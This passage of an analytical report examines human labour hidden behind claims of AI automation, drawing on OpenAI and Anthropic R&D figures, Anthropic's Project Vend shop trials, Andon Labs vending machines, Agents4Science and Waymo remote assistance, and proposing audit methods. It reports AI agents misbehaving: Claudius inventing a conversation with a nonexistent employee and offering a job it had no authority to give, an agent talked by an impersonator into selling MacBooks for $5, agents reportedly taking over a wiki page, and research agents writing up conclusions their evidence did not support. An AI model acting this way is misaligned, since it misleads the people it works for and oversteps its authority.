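OpenAI's ratio of 3.1 depends on whose days count as human labour. The company uses "researcher" for any member of its research organisation, including people who manage projects or build its infrastructure, but doesn't say whether that covers contractors. If staff work 1,000 days while agents run for 3,100, counting another 500 days of work by outside raters and annotators on the same research would lower the ratio from 3.1 to about 2.1. The number of agent days may also be slightly too low, because OpenAI's figures cover most but not all use of agents. *The work now within reach*, an OpenAI post addressed to customers, repeats the 3.1 figure as an example of what they could do with agents.

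AI's share of all work can mislead even if the measure counts everyone. If a laboratory has 100 tasks and Claude leads one, adding 33 new tasks that Claude also leads raises its share from 1 to 26 per cent, although people do the other 99 exactly as before. Anthropic does use Claude for work that nobody would otherwise have done. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one kind of error a thousandfold, and the engineer in charge estimated that they would have taken a person four years. A commenter on the blog of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, objected to measuring the fraction of work done by AI because AI changes what work a company does.

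The share of code written by AI has the same weakness. A 2025 post on the Redwood Research blog guessed that engineers would be less than twice as productive even if AI wrote 90 per cent of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce code of little value. An auditor who wants to know what happened to human work should therefore start with a fixed set of tasks that people used to do and find out who does each one now.

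A laboratory may have reason to overstate how much of its work is automated, to impress customers and investors, but Chan and colleagues worry that companies might understate it for fear of government intervention. An auditor therefore can't assume that every published figure is too high. Omissions are even harder to allow for. Fortune (2026) reported that, days before OpenAI published its research figures, evidence emerged that the company had not disclosed an incident in which its agents took over a German wiki page.

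Only OpenAI could have noticed that its help channel had gone quiet, and it didn't have to tell anyone. Outsiders rely almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases of information from companies", according to *When AI Builds AI*, a January 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. Outside reviewers can make such releases more useful by showing what evidence they rest on. For example, Anthropic concluded in early 2026 that its model Opus 4.6 could not easily automate the jobs of its entry-level researchers, and METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* pointed out that this conclusion rested mainly on a survey of 16 staff.

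Anthropic wants other laboratories to be able to reproduce its index and outsiders to validate it, according to Campbell (2026) in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*. It also plans to embed evaluators from several organisations with access comparable to that of its own employees, according to Ghaffary in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*. The evaluators could compare the index with what people in the office do, and see whether engineers are quietly repairing work that Claude is supposed to have led. But ordinary employees usually can't see what a company pays its data suppliers, so evaluators who wanted to count the suppliers' workers would also have to ask for the invoices.

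## Trials of organisations run by AI agents

The laboratories' figures describe agents working in organisations run by people. Since 2025, a few experiments have put agents nominally in charge of a shop, a research project or a scientific conference. The organisers published long accounts that describe much of the help they gave the agents, so a reader can list the tasks that people still did.

### Who ran Anthropic's shop

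For about a month in 2025, an agent based on Anthropic's model Claude ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office. The shop was a fridge with baskets on top and a tablet for payments. Andon Labs, a company that evaluates AI systems, ran the trial with Anthropic. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices and dealt with customers over chat, as Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes.

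Under its instructions, Claudius could pay Andon Labs staff an hourly fee to restock or inspect the machine, and could ask them questions for free. Andon Labs also acted as the wholesaler, without Claudius knowing. An auditor who relied on Claudius's records would wrongly conclude that the supplier was independent.

The shop lost money, but readers can't tell how much of the loss was labour, because the published instructions have a placeholder where the hourly fee should be. The steepest loss came when Claudius, the AI agent running the shop, bought metal cubes and priced them below cost. The trial was designed so that the shop paid nothing for advice, although somebody had to give it. For example, when Claudius said it had discussed restocking with "Sarah", an Andon Labs employee told it that she did not exist. A customer also asked why the shop offered a staff discount when nearly all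 its customers were staff. Claudius announced a plan to drop discount codes but was offering them again within days.

Anthropic's *Project Vend* report of December 2025 covers a second phase, with newer models, better tools and further shops in New York and London. Loss-making weeks largely disappeared. Claudius still had no means of paying, so a person had to check every purchase. Claudius also got an AI manager, Seymour Cash, which was supposed to stop it giving money away but approved about eight requests for leniency for every one it refused.

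People caught the agents' worst mistakes. Both agents were ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions for January until an employee told them that a 1958 American law bans such contracts. Claudius offered an employee a job as a security guard at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage, and a colleague pointed out that it had no authority to hire. When Claudius announced that another employee had been elected chief executive, the project's overseers had to take back control. Anthropic concluded that the agents "still needed a great deal of human support".

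Anthropic disclosed these jobs, some of them only in passing. The Decoder describes a diagram from the report that shows Andon Labs as the logistics partner. The report's acknowledgements thank Andon Labs for building the equipment and software and keeping the shelves full, and two colleagues for doing the same in their own offices. But the report doesn't state whether the profits it charts are net of anyone's wages. Andon Labs also bought a laser engraver to put logos on the metal cubes itself. After that, the cubes became much easier to sell at a profit. If nobody charged the shop for the engraving, part of that profit came from unpaid labour.

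Restocking makes the shop dependent on people, but it isn't relocated labour, because somebody has to fill any office fridge. The trial removed the manager's step. Suppose a person used to spend three hours a week choosing stock, setting prices and finding suppliers. If staff now spend an hour approving purchases, an hour reading the agent's messages and half an hour on refunds, the relocation ratio is about 0.83. These hours are invented, and Anthropic did not publish the real ones.

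### Seven machines and a shop on the street

Andon Labs was more direct about its own part in its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025), which covers seven agent-run vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. None of the agents had made a meaningful profit "despite regular intervention" by the company's team. Staff read almost every exchange with customers, reviewed outgoing emails, paid refunds by hand and made the final purchases. They stopped an email asking MIT to license its algorithms to a vending business. When somebody copied an Andon Labs employee's profile and persuaded an agent to sell MacBooks for $5 each, no order went out, because a person still had to place it.

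The report also describes an accidental withdrawal test. While customers were asking for refunds, the Andon Labs team did not respond for half an hour. The agent acting as chief executive could not pay the refunds itself. It filled its notes with talk of a "nuclear" payment crisis and created pointless tasks. The incident showed that the business depended on people for refunds.

The seven machines had total sales of a little over $14,000, or about $2,000 each. If a quarter of that was left after paying for the goods, each machine made about $500, which would pay for about 17 hours of human work at $30 an hour. Staff who read almost every conversation would use up those hours quickly.

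In 2026 Andon Labs opened Andon Market, a shop in San Francisco managed by an agent called Luna. Andon Labs co-founder Lukas Petersson says the shop has no human "decision-makers", according to Fortune (2026). Luna hired two full-time workers, whom Andon Labs formally employs with guaranteed pay. An Axios reporter found that they greet customers and restock the shelves (*We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to*, 2026).

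Petersson's phrase is accurate about who makes the decisions, and the company is open about its workers, but calling the business AI-run leaves out the people who work most of the hours. The founders told Good Morning America that the lease cost about $7,500 a month and that Luna had spent around $15,000 on stock and sold $2,000 worth. Two people working 40 hours a week at $25 an hour would cost $2,000 a week, as much as the shop had made in sales by then. The founders present the shop as an experiment in finding failures, not as a good way to run a shop.

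### What authors declared at Agents4Science

Some organisers have asked participants to report the human share of the work. In *Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science*, Bianchi, Queen and colleagues (2025) describe an online conference they held in October 2025, at which every paper had to have an AI system as its main author. The human co-authors had to declare how much AI had contributed to forming the hypothesis, designing and running the experiments, analysing the results and writing the paper. For each stage they chose one of four bands, from at least 95 per cent human to at least 95 per cent AI.

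Of the 253 complete submissions, 23.3 per cent declared that AI did at least 95 per cent of the work at every stage, compared with 14.9 per cent of accepted papers. Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better work tended to involve people more. The evidence is thin because only 48 papers were accepted. About seven of them made this declaration, and about 11 would be expected if acceptance had nothing to do with the declarations, so the gap could be due to chance. The share declaring that AI did most of the work at every stage was nearly the same for all submissions (56.7 per cent) as for accepted papers (55.3 per cent). People tended to contribute more to the hypothesis and experiments than to the analysis and writing.

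Bianchi and colleagues describe no check on whether the declarations were true. Authors at a conference for AI-led papers had a reason to play down the human part, whereas researchers elsewhere often hide their use of AI. The bands also don't specify a unit, such as words or time. If a researcher spends two days choosing a question and discarding bad drafts, and a model writes the paper in ten minutes, the model has produced almost all of the words but accounts for very little of the project's time. The form had no stage for checking the result or choosing which draft to submit, though some authors described work of this kind in their comments, including correcting faulty code and finding invented references.

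The references offer a partial cross-check, because the organisers ran an automatic web search for every reference in every submission. The search found all the references in 111 papers and flagged at least one as possibly invented in the other 142. A search can miss a real but obscure source, but so many flags suggest that many human co-authors did not check their reference lists. In those cases the checking had not moved to the human authors, and either the conference's software did it or nobody did. The organisers have published the papers and the checklists, so an auditor could test whether authors who declared more human writing left fewer suspect references.

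AI models also did most of the reviewing. Three of them reviewed all 253 papers, and only the 79 with the highest average scores went to a human expert. This spared experts from reading 174 papers, which is useful if the models rejected the right ones. The models' reviewing depended on earlier human work, because the organisers had tuned their instructions until their scores resembled human scores from past conferences. One model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, still differed from the human experts by an average of 2.73 points on a six-point scale. The organisers made the final decisions.

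### Research that agents did and people judged

In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) took the central question from each of two unpublished papers and gave it to an agent running Claude Opus 4.8, with $3,000 of model use, rented processors and six days. The people who had written the papers then reviewed the agent's work as if for a leading conference. They knew the exact questions very well, which a conference's reviewers may not.

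The agents surveyed the literature, repaired faulty computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. Nine of the 11 colleagues who answered a survey question before the trial had expected an agent to get stuck in errors it couldn't resolve. The agents got past every error except one software bug. This is good evidence that agents can take over engineering that a researcher would otherwise do. Both papers still failed, scoring two and one out of six. The agents had tested their ideas on small or hand-picked data, dropped the ambitious ideas early and written up negative results that the evidence didn't support.

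The paper's summary states that the agents did all the engineering "without human help", but its later sections list what people did. The team fixed the bug in the software connecting the model to its tools, extended the original five-day deadline by a day, and asked the agents to rewrite papers that were too hard to read. It also supplied passwords and set up storage for the agents' code. Kirgis and colleagues fairly count most of this as logistics, and they deserve credit for recording it. But the bug fix shows that a count of interventions is a poor measure of dependency. That single repair by a person restarted the agents automatically 19 times across the two runs, and without it somebody would have had to deal with each crash.

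The researchers who wrote the original papers also wrote the questions and helped set the budgets. Their reviews of the agents' papers took days. The agents also had AI reviewers, which found many of the same flaws but listed them among trivial ones, and usually gave a "weak reject" where the human experts rejected the papers outright. Since both of the agents' papers were bad, the trial can't show whether AI reviewers would recognise a good one.

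The original authors could judge so well because they had spent months answering the same questions themselves. Like Bainbridge's plant operators, a researcher who gives a question to an agent to avoid that work will be less able to judge its answer.

The result calls for caution because it rests on only two questions, and because the reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and might have preferred their own approach. Some of the core team are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit, and they acknowledge that this could have shaped the design. But when the team repeated one experiment with an OpenAI model, they saw much the same failures.

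Other AI-assisted papers have passed peer review, with people doing more of the work. *The Agentic Scientist* (2026) describes a paper on a method for training neural networks, which an artificial life conference accepted as a talk. The researchers used an agent for parts of the project, then verified and edited the manuscript thoroughly, and they stress that the paper was not the system's unaltered output. Acceptances are also difficult to use as evidence because, as Kirgis and colleagues point out, a developer can submit many papers and report only the successes, which hides the human work of choosing between the papers.

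### 722 manuscripts and their readers

The judges in the trial by Kirgis and colleagues were part of the project. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematics manuscripts produced by a model it had not released (*Sharing AI progress in mathematics*). Many include proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. The company reportedly warned that results without such proofs could contain errors (The Next Web, 2026, *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*).

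A Lean proof removes most of the checking, though a mathematician still has to confirm that the formal statement means what the paper claims. Without one, somebody has to read the argument. Human authors normally understand a proof before publishing it, but the first person to understand a machine's proof may be a reader. Suppose 200 of the manuscripts lack a formal proof and a specialist needs 30 hours to check each one. That would take 6,000 hours, more than three years of full-time work, and none of it would appear in OpenAI's accounts. The maintainers of cURL likewise had to check reports that took their senders almost no effort.

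Nobody has to read the proofs, however. If only 20 of the 200 interest anyone, readers will spend 600 hours checking those and the other 180 will stay unchecked, which does little harm until somebody relies on one. OpenAI's model, or another one, may also translate more of the proofs into Lean, which would remove much of the checking work. The release may therefore pass checking to outsiders, but it is too recent to show how much has passed to them.

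### What a demonstration can't show

The trials left people with jobs at nearly every stage.

| Stage | Project Vend, second phase | Agents4Science | Kirgis and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Choosing the task | Anthropic and Andon Labs | human co-authors, to varying degrees | authors of the original papers |
| Set-up | Andon Labs built the equipment and software | organisers built the AI reviewers and checks | team adapted the software and supplied access |
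| Physical work | Andon Labs and office staff filled the shelves | none reported | none reported |
| Correction | staff approved purchases and stopped bad deals | some co-authors fixed code and references | team fixed a bug, added a day, asked for rewrites |
| Judging | Anthropic | 79 expert reviews, then the organisers | authors of the original papers |

These lists don't show how much human work the same arrangement would need once it was routine. Set-up makes up a large share of the human work in a short trial, as labelling does for a model that is soon replaced. Anthropic's employees also spent months trying to trick Claudius, which most customers wouldn't do, so the trial probably needed more correction than an ordinary shop would.

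Trials also understate the need for people in other ways. Rare failures may not occur before the trial ends. If a fault that only a person can fix occurs at random, once every three months on average, a one-month trial has a 72 per cent chance of missing it. Small trials are also easier to supervise. Andon Labs could read almost every conversation because it had only seven machines, and its report already describes reading everything the agents produce as unsustainable. Organisers' help is also usually unpaid. Andon Labs found that reminders from its staff or from well-meaning customers helped keep the agents on track, and a business with indifferent customers would have to pay somebody to give them.

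A demonstration can't rule out unreported help either, because the people who run it also decide what counts as help. The two descriptions of the engineering by Kirgis and colleagues differ though nobody hid anything, much as Forsythe's programmers left out parts of their own labour. Anthropic did let outsiders take over when it handed Claudius to Wall Street Journal reporters, who tested whether strangers could talk the agents into giving things away and succeeded in getting free goods. But measuring how much the shop relied on its organisers would have required running it without them.

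## How to audit an institution for relocated labour

Running Claudius's shop without its organisers would have shown how much it needed them. An auditor can try something similar at an ordinary institution, but first has to find the people whose absence might matter. The auditor can find only some of them from any one source, such as workers, invoices, official letters or software logs, so a thorough audit uses them all, in a set order. The auditor decides what to count and where to stop counting, records who did what before the change, and lists everyone who handles the output afterwards. The auditor then compares the organisation's records of tasks, time, money and people, interviews workers and suppliers, tests the findings, and reports the result as a range. At the claims office that dropped its approvals, the audit succeeds if it finds the 600 hours of work that replaced the original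 1,000.

### Fixing the unit and the starting point

The unit of output should be something a customer would consider finished. If the claims office counts every decision, it counts its 500 wrong ones as finished, although staff will have to go back to them. A better unit is a claim that the office settles and nobody reopens within 90 days. The standard for deciding claims also has to stay the same. To check this, an experienced clerk could decide 200 old claims and 200 new ones again without knowing which were which. If the model approves claims that the office used to refuse, some of the saving comes from a lower standard.

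The auditor should write down the audit boundary before seeing any figures, because the relocation ratio depends on it and the organisation might otherwise pick the boundary that makes it look best. The auditor should draw one line around the work the organisation already counts, which here is the staff approvals, and another around everyone whose work on claims might have changed when the approvals stopped, whoever pays them. If the second line is too tight, the audit misses relocated hours and the ratio comes out too low.

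An old routine is hard to reconstruct once it has gone. The office's log would list 10,000 approvals, but it wouldn't show that clerks also recognised dishonest garages or phoned customers about missing receipts. An auditor who sat beside the clerks for two weeks would see that work. If the approvals have already stopped, the auditor can interview former clerks or watch a similar office where clerks still do approvals.

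A similar office also helps to separate the effect of the change from existing trends. Suppose the claims office bought 200 hours of contractor review before the change and 450 after it. If a similar office that kept its approvals went from 200 hours to 300 over the same period, only 150 of the extra 250 hours count as relocated labour, and the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.5.

### Everyone who touches a claim

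The auditor lists the roles by following a random sample of claims from start to finish and noting each person who opened, checked, changed or disputed one. A second sample should come from complaints and reversed payments, because a random sample can miss the people who repair claims that go wrong. If one claim in 20 goes wrong, 50 random claims have about a one in 13 chance of including no wrong ones.

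Labellers and the engineer who restarts the server do not handle individual claims. The auditor can find them by asking what the model needed before it made its first decision, and whom the office phones when the system stops. The engineer belongs on the list even if she did no work on the system during the month being audited.

Waymo's letter to Senator Markey shows how long such a list can get. Besides its 70 remote agents, the company mentions professional drivers who test its technology, outside firms that help run its overseas centres, supervisors who check agents' answers, and instructors who train the agents. Waymo listed many of its local jobs to show how much employment it creates, but the same passages would be a good starting point for an auditor.

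### Four records that should agree

Each group's hours can be worked out in three ways, and the answers ought to be close:

hours = tasks × time per task = payments ÷ hourly rate = people × hours each

The contractors at the claims office opened 2,500 claims and spent about six minutes on each, or about 250 hours in total. Their employer charged $3,200 at an agreed $10 an hour, which is 320 hours and matches two reviewers working 160 hours each. The contractors may have spent the other 70 hours waiting, training or working for another department. The records don't show which, but the auditor now knows to ask about those hours.

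| Hidden work | Hours | What reveals it | How the auditor finds the hours |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling | 100 | money: an invoice for 2,000 labelled claims | times a sample of labels, at about three minutes each |
| Contractor review | 250 | people: two outside accounts on the claims system | multiplies the claims they opened by the time each stayed open |
| Cleanup | 150 | tasks: 500 decisions that staff later reversed | compares timesheets with interviews |
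| Customers' disputes | 100 | time: call lengths in the telephone system | multiplies 500 calls by 12 minutes |

Cleanup is the hardest to find. At 18 minutes for each reversed decision, staff must have spent about 150 hours on corrections, but the claims team's timesheets show only 60. The complaints team did the other 90 and recorded them as customer service. Nobody was hiding the work, but an auditor who read only the claims team's timesheets would have had no reason to look further.

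Some companies already collect most of the data an auditor would need about remote assistance. Waymo logs every interaction between an agent and a vehicle, and assesses agents partly on how long they take, so it could calculate the hours its agents spend helping cars. Aurora's software starts recording when a remote specialist opens it and links the session to that person's account, according to Interiano.

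### Asking workers and suppliers

Interviews explain the gaps between records, provided that managers don't choose who takes part. Fairwork (2025), a research project at the Oxford Internet Institute that scores companies on how they treat workers, studied the data-labelling company Appen at a site in Cavite, the Philippines. The researchers visited the site and handed out a flyer, which Appen's managers also emailed to everyone. A code on the flyer led to a page where workers could leave contact details other than a work email address. The researchers collected 129 valid survey responses, from about 9 per cent of the workforce, and interviewed 14 people for about an hour each. They paid participants more than the local living wage.

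The interviews show how much recorded time can differ from the time people work. On some projects, Appen measured "tool time", the time a worker spent submitting tasks, and began counting idle time after two minutes without activity. Marites, Fairwork's name for a worker who tags thousands of images a day, said colleagues clicked one another's mice so they could go to the toilet. Another worker, Carlos, said workers had to do overtime if a power cut made them miss their target. So tool time includes minutes when the worker was away from the computer and leaves out time spent waiting for the power to return.

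Fairwork did not try to recruit a representative sample, because it wanted to understand how managers applied their policies. An auditor who intends to multiply the answers by the size of the workforce needs a random sample. With replies from 129 workers chosen at random from 1,400, they could estimate the share who do unpaid overtime to within about eight percentage points.

Auditors need to ask suppliers different questions. Suppliers can say how many people worked on a client's orders, for how long, and whether they subcontracted any of the work.

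### Taking people away

The most direct measure of dependency is a withdrawal test. The claims office could simulate one without sending its contractors home or paying any claim wrongly. It would record the model's decision on each doubtful claim, then let the contractors correct it as usual. If they change 400 of the 2,500 decisions they see, and all the changes are right, the office would make 900 wrong decisions without them instead of 500, raising its error rate from 5 to 9 per cent.

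Each wrong decision takes staff and customers half an hour to put right. Without the contractors' checking there would be 400 more, which would take 200 hours. The checking takes 250 hours, so it uses more human time than it saves. The office may still want it, because some customers would never notice that they had been underpaid.

A paper test can't show how people would adapt. Staff might learn to spot the errors, or the complaints team might fall so far behind that every claim slowed down. To find out, an auditor would have to remove the reviewers for a few days, first from low-value claims that the office can easily correct. A week without labellers would be too short to reveal anything, but the office could retrain the model without its latest batch of labels and compare the two versions.

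Accidents can test a system's dependence on people in ways that no company would agree to. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights along major roads in San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic light as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a person to confirm. Waymo (2025) reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day, but so many asked for confirmation that a backlog built up, and slow replies added to the congestion in some places. At least three Waymo cars got in the way of emergency services, and one ambulance lost 40 minutes, according to an account of a later hearing by SFCTA, the city's transport authority.

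A surge in requests has much the same effect as a strike by most of the agents. If 2,000 cars asked for help at once and each request took 30 seconds, 70 agents would need more than 14 minutes to clear the queue. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving safety at Carnegie Mellon University, told Fortune (2025) that the cause seemed to be an "operational management failure", not a fault in the cars' software. That is a reasonable way to assign blame, but it also means that the service depended on having enough people on duty.

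Missing staff may also have an effect out of proportion to their number. An analysis from Stanford CIS, the university's centre for internet law, noted that some stopped robotaxis were blocking others, so one car without an answer could hold up several that didn't need one. Some of the work moved outside the company as well. Officials and Waymo agreed at the hearing that they relied too much on police and firefighters to move disabled vehicles.

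The blackout is weaker evidence about an ordinary day. Traffic would have been slow even without robotaxis, since police were directing it by hand and the city had advised people to stay at home. Cars also encountered thousands of dark signals that they would never normally see. Waymo's hourly records of requests and waiting times would separate these causes better than any outside account.

A strike or a public holiday is a cleaner test, because workers are absent while customers still make the same requests. Managers often arrange cover, though, so the auditor has to check who stepped in. A pause in orders is a poor test, because a client that has stopped sending work presumably expects its product to function without that work. Appen, for example, puts workers on unpaid "mandatory time off" when a client has no tasks for them.

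### Human signs in response times

Outsiders can look for hidden labour by timing a company's answers, since they can't send its staff home. They might submit the same request every hour for a month and note how long each reply takes. If 7,500 of the claims office's 10,000 decisions arrive within seconds and the rest take at least several minutes, somebody is probably checking the slower ones.

Queues give people away because human work is slow and staff numbers are hard to change quickly. If one reviewer handles claims that arrive at random and vary in length, a standard queueing formula gives the average wait:

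wait = time per claim × busy share ÷ (1 − busy share)

If a reviewer takes six minutes per claim, customers wait an average of six minutes when the reviewer is busy half the time, 24 minutes when the reviewer is busy 80 per cent of the time, and almost two hours at 95 per cent. Claims can queue for software too, but if a program took two seconds per claim, customers would wait an average of only 38 seconds when it was busy 95 per cent of the time, and the office could rent another computer.

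Shifts and holidays can show where hidden workers are. If a company in New York answers more slowly on Philippine public holidays, it probably relies on people in the Philippines. Breaks and handovers may also leave a daily pattern, although good staffing can hide it. Waymo lists typical shifts of 5 a.m. to 2 p.m., 1 p.m. to 10 p.m. and 9 p.m. to 6 a.m., which overlap by an hour at each change.

An auditor has to rule out other explanations, since computers also get busier during the day and a company might release its answers in batches. Timing something certainly automatic, such as a request for an account balance, gives a comparison. The length of a delay is also a poor measure of the amount of work, since a claim that comes back after 40 minutes may have spent 34 of them in a queue.

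The test detects only people who work between the request and the answer. It would have suited Nate, a shopping app that allegedly had workers place orders by hand, because a customer could have ordered the same shirt at different hours. It can't detect the contractors who read old ChatGPT conversations, people who label data before a system launches, or people who fix its mistakes afterwards.

### The staffing bound

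Where a company publishes its staff numbers, an outsider can calculate the most help its customers could be getting. If A people are on duty, they can give at most 60A minutes of help in an hour. Sharing that among V vehicles in service gives a ceiling:

assistance per vehicle-hour ≤ 60A ÷ V minutes

On 17 February 2026 Waymo had about 70 remote agents on duty for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. That is about 1.4 minutes of agent time per vehicle per hour (60 × 70 ÷ 3,000), compared with 60 minutes for a taxi driver. In its letter to Markey, Waymo treats its ratio of operators to vehicles as confidential, but the letter gives both numbers, so anybody can work out the average.

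The result is a ceiling only if all 3,000 cars were on the road, and they probably weren't. Waymo's cars drive more than four million miles a week. At an average of 15 miles an hour, that would take about 267,000 hours, and the agents' 11,760 hours on duty would allow up to 2.6 minutes of help for each hour of driving. Dividing by the 400,000 weekly rides instead avoids guessing the speed and gives a ceiling of about 1.8 minutes a ride. Agents also spend some of their shift waiting for requests, so the real figure must be lower.

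The calculation includes the specialist team that handles collisions but omits everyone else who supports the cars, including test drivers, mechanics, data workers, couriers who close doors and firefighters who move stalled vehicles. Waymo says it is creating thousands of jobs for mechanics, drivers and operations staff. Every thousand people working 40 hours a week would add six minutes of labour to each ride, more than three times the ceiling for remote assistance. Taxis also need mechanics and cleaners, so only part of this labour would be relocated.

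An average also hides busy moments. Even if the average is at most 1.4 minutes an hour, one car could get 20 minutes of help while the rest get none, or a backlog could form during a blackout.

The same method works for the claims office. Its two reviewers are on duty for a combined 320 hours a month, so they can spend at most 1.9 minutes on the average claim. According to the task log, they spend 1.5 minutes.

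### Reporting a range

By this stage the auditor has several estimates for most groups, and should publish the spread.

| Work | Lowest (hours) | Best estimate (hours) | Highest (hours) | Main reason for the spread |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Labelling | 50 | 100 | 100 | the labels may also serve the next 10,000 claims |
| Contractor review | 250 | 250 | 320 | 70 hours that the task log can't explain |
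| Cleanup | 120 | 150 | 180 | staff estimated part of it from memory |
| Customers' disputes | 100 | 100 | 200 | calls leave out time spent on forms and letters |
| Total | 520 | 600 | 800 | |
| Relocation ratio | 0.52 | 0.60 | 0.80 | |

The four groups are unlikely to all be at their highest or all at their lowest, so the true ratio is probably nearer the middle of the range. Even at either extreme, at least half of the removed work is still going on and at least a fifth has ended. The customers' row has the widest spread, and a survey of a few hundred people who disputed a decision would narrow it more cheaply than another month of reading invoices.

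The audit needs a separate entry for how much the institution depends on each group, because total hours don't measure this. For the contractors, it would be the rise in wrong decisions from 5 to 9 per cent. For the engineer, it might be the number of days the office could keep running without her after a fault.

### Objections to auditing

Managers who know how the audit works can rename the work or move it outside the institution. Renaming usually changes only one record. If the office files contractor review under computing costs, the reviewers still need accounts on the claims system, and their names still appear beside the claims they open. Moving the work outside hides it better. If the office buys finished decisions from a supplier for $3,000 a month, it may hold no record of people at all. The auditor can still divide the price by the lowest plausible wage to get an upper limit on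 the hours worked. At $2 an hour, the limit is 1,500 hours a month. That is too high to be useful as an estimate, but publishing it as the upper end of the range gives the office a good reason to get the actual hours from its supplier.

Contracts may also forbid a supplier to talk. A confidentiality clause usually protects the buyer, so a buyer that has asked for an audit can release its suppliers from it, but an outsider cannot. Chan and colleagues suggest that companies could share sensitive figures only with auditors or officials, who might then publish totals for the whole industry. According to its FAQ, Fairwork removes identifying details from its interviews with suppliers unless they agree otherwise. These arrangements give the auditor access, but the public then has to trust the auditor's account.

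The privacy objection is strong, because measuring hidden work can make poorly paid jobs worse. Carlos told Fairwork that managers had warned a colleague for resting his eyes. In March 2025, after discussions with Fairwork, Appen stopped using software that could monitor workers' screens. Chan and colleagues also see privacy as a problem for the time-tracking software they propose for AI researchers. An audit needs the hours for each role but not a record of each person. One method is to ask workers at random moments what they are doing. If 250 of 1,000 replies are "reviewing", reviewing takes about a quarter of the group's time, give or take three percentage points. The auditor can discard the names straight away, but that doesn't protect the insurer's only server engineer, because the figure for her role would describe her alone. She should be able to refuse.

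Adding together hours of different kinds of work hides a lot, which is why the table keeps the groups apart. Weighting the hours by pay would be worse, because an organisation could improve its ratio by paying its contractors less or by passing more of the work to people it doesn't pay. At $30 an hour for staff, $10 for outside workers and nothing for customers, the approvals cost $30,000 and the work that replaced them costs $8,000, so the ratio falls from 0.6 to 0.27.

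The last objection is that a wide enough boundary includes everybody. The claims office needs electricity, which needs power-station workers, who need farmers. This is easy to answer for relocated labour, because the ratio includes only changes in hours, and the power station employs the same people whether clerks or a model approve the claims. Along a chain of suppliers, the auditor can stop when the remaining hours are too few to matter. If each tier of suppliers adds no more than a fifth as many hours as the tier before, all the uncounted tiers together add at most a quarter of the hours in the last tier counted.

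Dependency is harder to limit, since the office would stop without the power station, but it would have stopped before the change too. The auditor should compare the new process with the old one and list the people the office needs now but didn't need then, along with those it no longer needs.

### What Fairwork's audits count

Fairwork already sends outsiders to examine the labour behind AI. Its principles cover pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation. Each is worth two points, and a company can earn the second only after the first. Researchers compare documents, managers' evidence and workers' accounts, and reviewers from outside the team score the evidence separately. A missing point means the researchers couldn't confirm good practice, not necessarily that they found bad practice. Appen scored four out of ten and made 15 changes during the assessment. Fairwork (2026),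 published in March, assesses Tinkogroup, a data-annotation company based in Estonia, under the same principles.

Companies that buy data work can also apply for Fairwork certification, which *Certification Pathways* describes in four phases. Fairwork maps the company's suppliers and interviews workers, agrees a plan with the company, helps carry it out, and returns one to two years later to check. A company can pay for the first two phases alone, as an audit. A company that continues gets an "Onboard" badge early and an "Endorsed" badge after the follow-up. The "Onboard" badge therefore shows that a company has found its problems and planned to fix them, but workers' conditions may not have changed yet. The audit report stays confidential unless the company publishes it.

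None of the principles covers how much work people do for a given product. Fairwork comes close, because it needs to know workers' hours to check that they earn the minimum wage for all of them. At the Cavite site, about 1,400 data workers on eight-hour shifts, five days a week, could supply up to 56,000 hours a week. The report doesn't divide these hours among Appen's clients, so nobody could assign them to a particular model. If Fairwork also asked each supplier how many hours went into each client's orders, its audit of an insurer would supply most of the labelling and contractor rows in the table, but not the rows for customers or the insurer's own staff.

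American laws on human review mostly don't require companies to report quantities either. Khan (2026), in *Co-opting or Centering the Human Worker in the Digital Age*, sorts recent bills by how much they require of the human reviewer. Some of the weakest only make a company report whether, and to what extent, a person takes part in a decision. Others excuse a business from disclosing its use of AI if a person has reviewed the document, and a quick glance may count as review. Stricter bills could leave better evidence. One in California would make an employer's reviewer gather independent evidence about a worker before relying on an algorithm's recommendation to dismiss them, and an auditor could read that evidence to see whether anyone had done the work.
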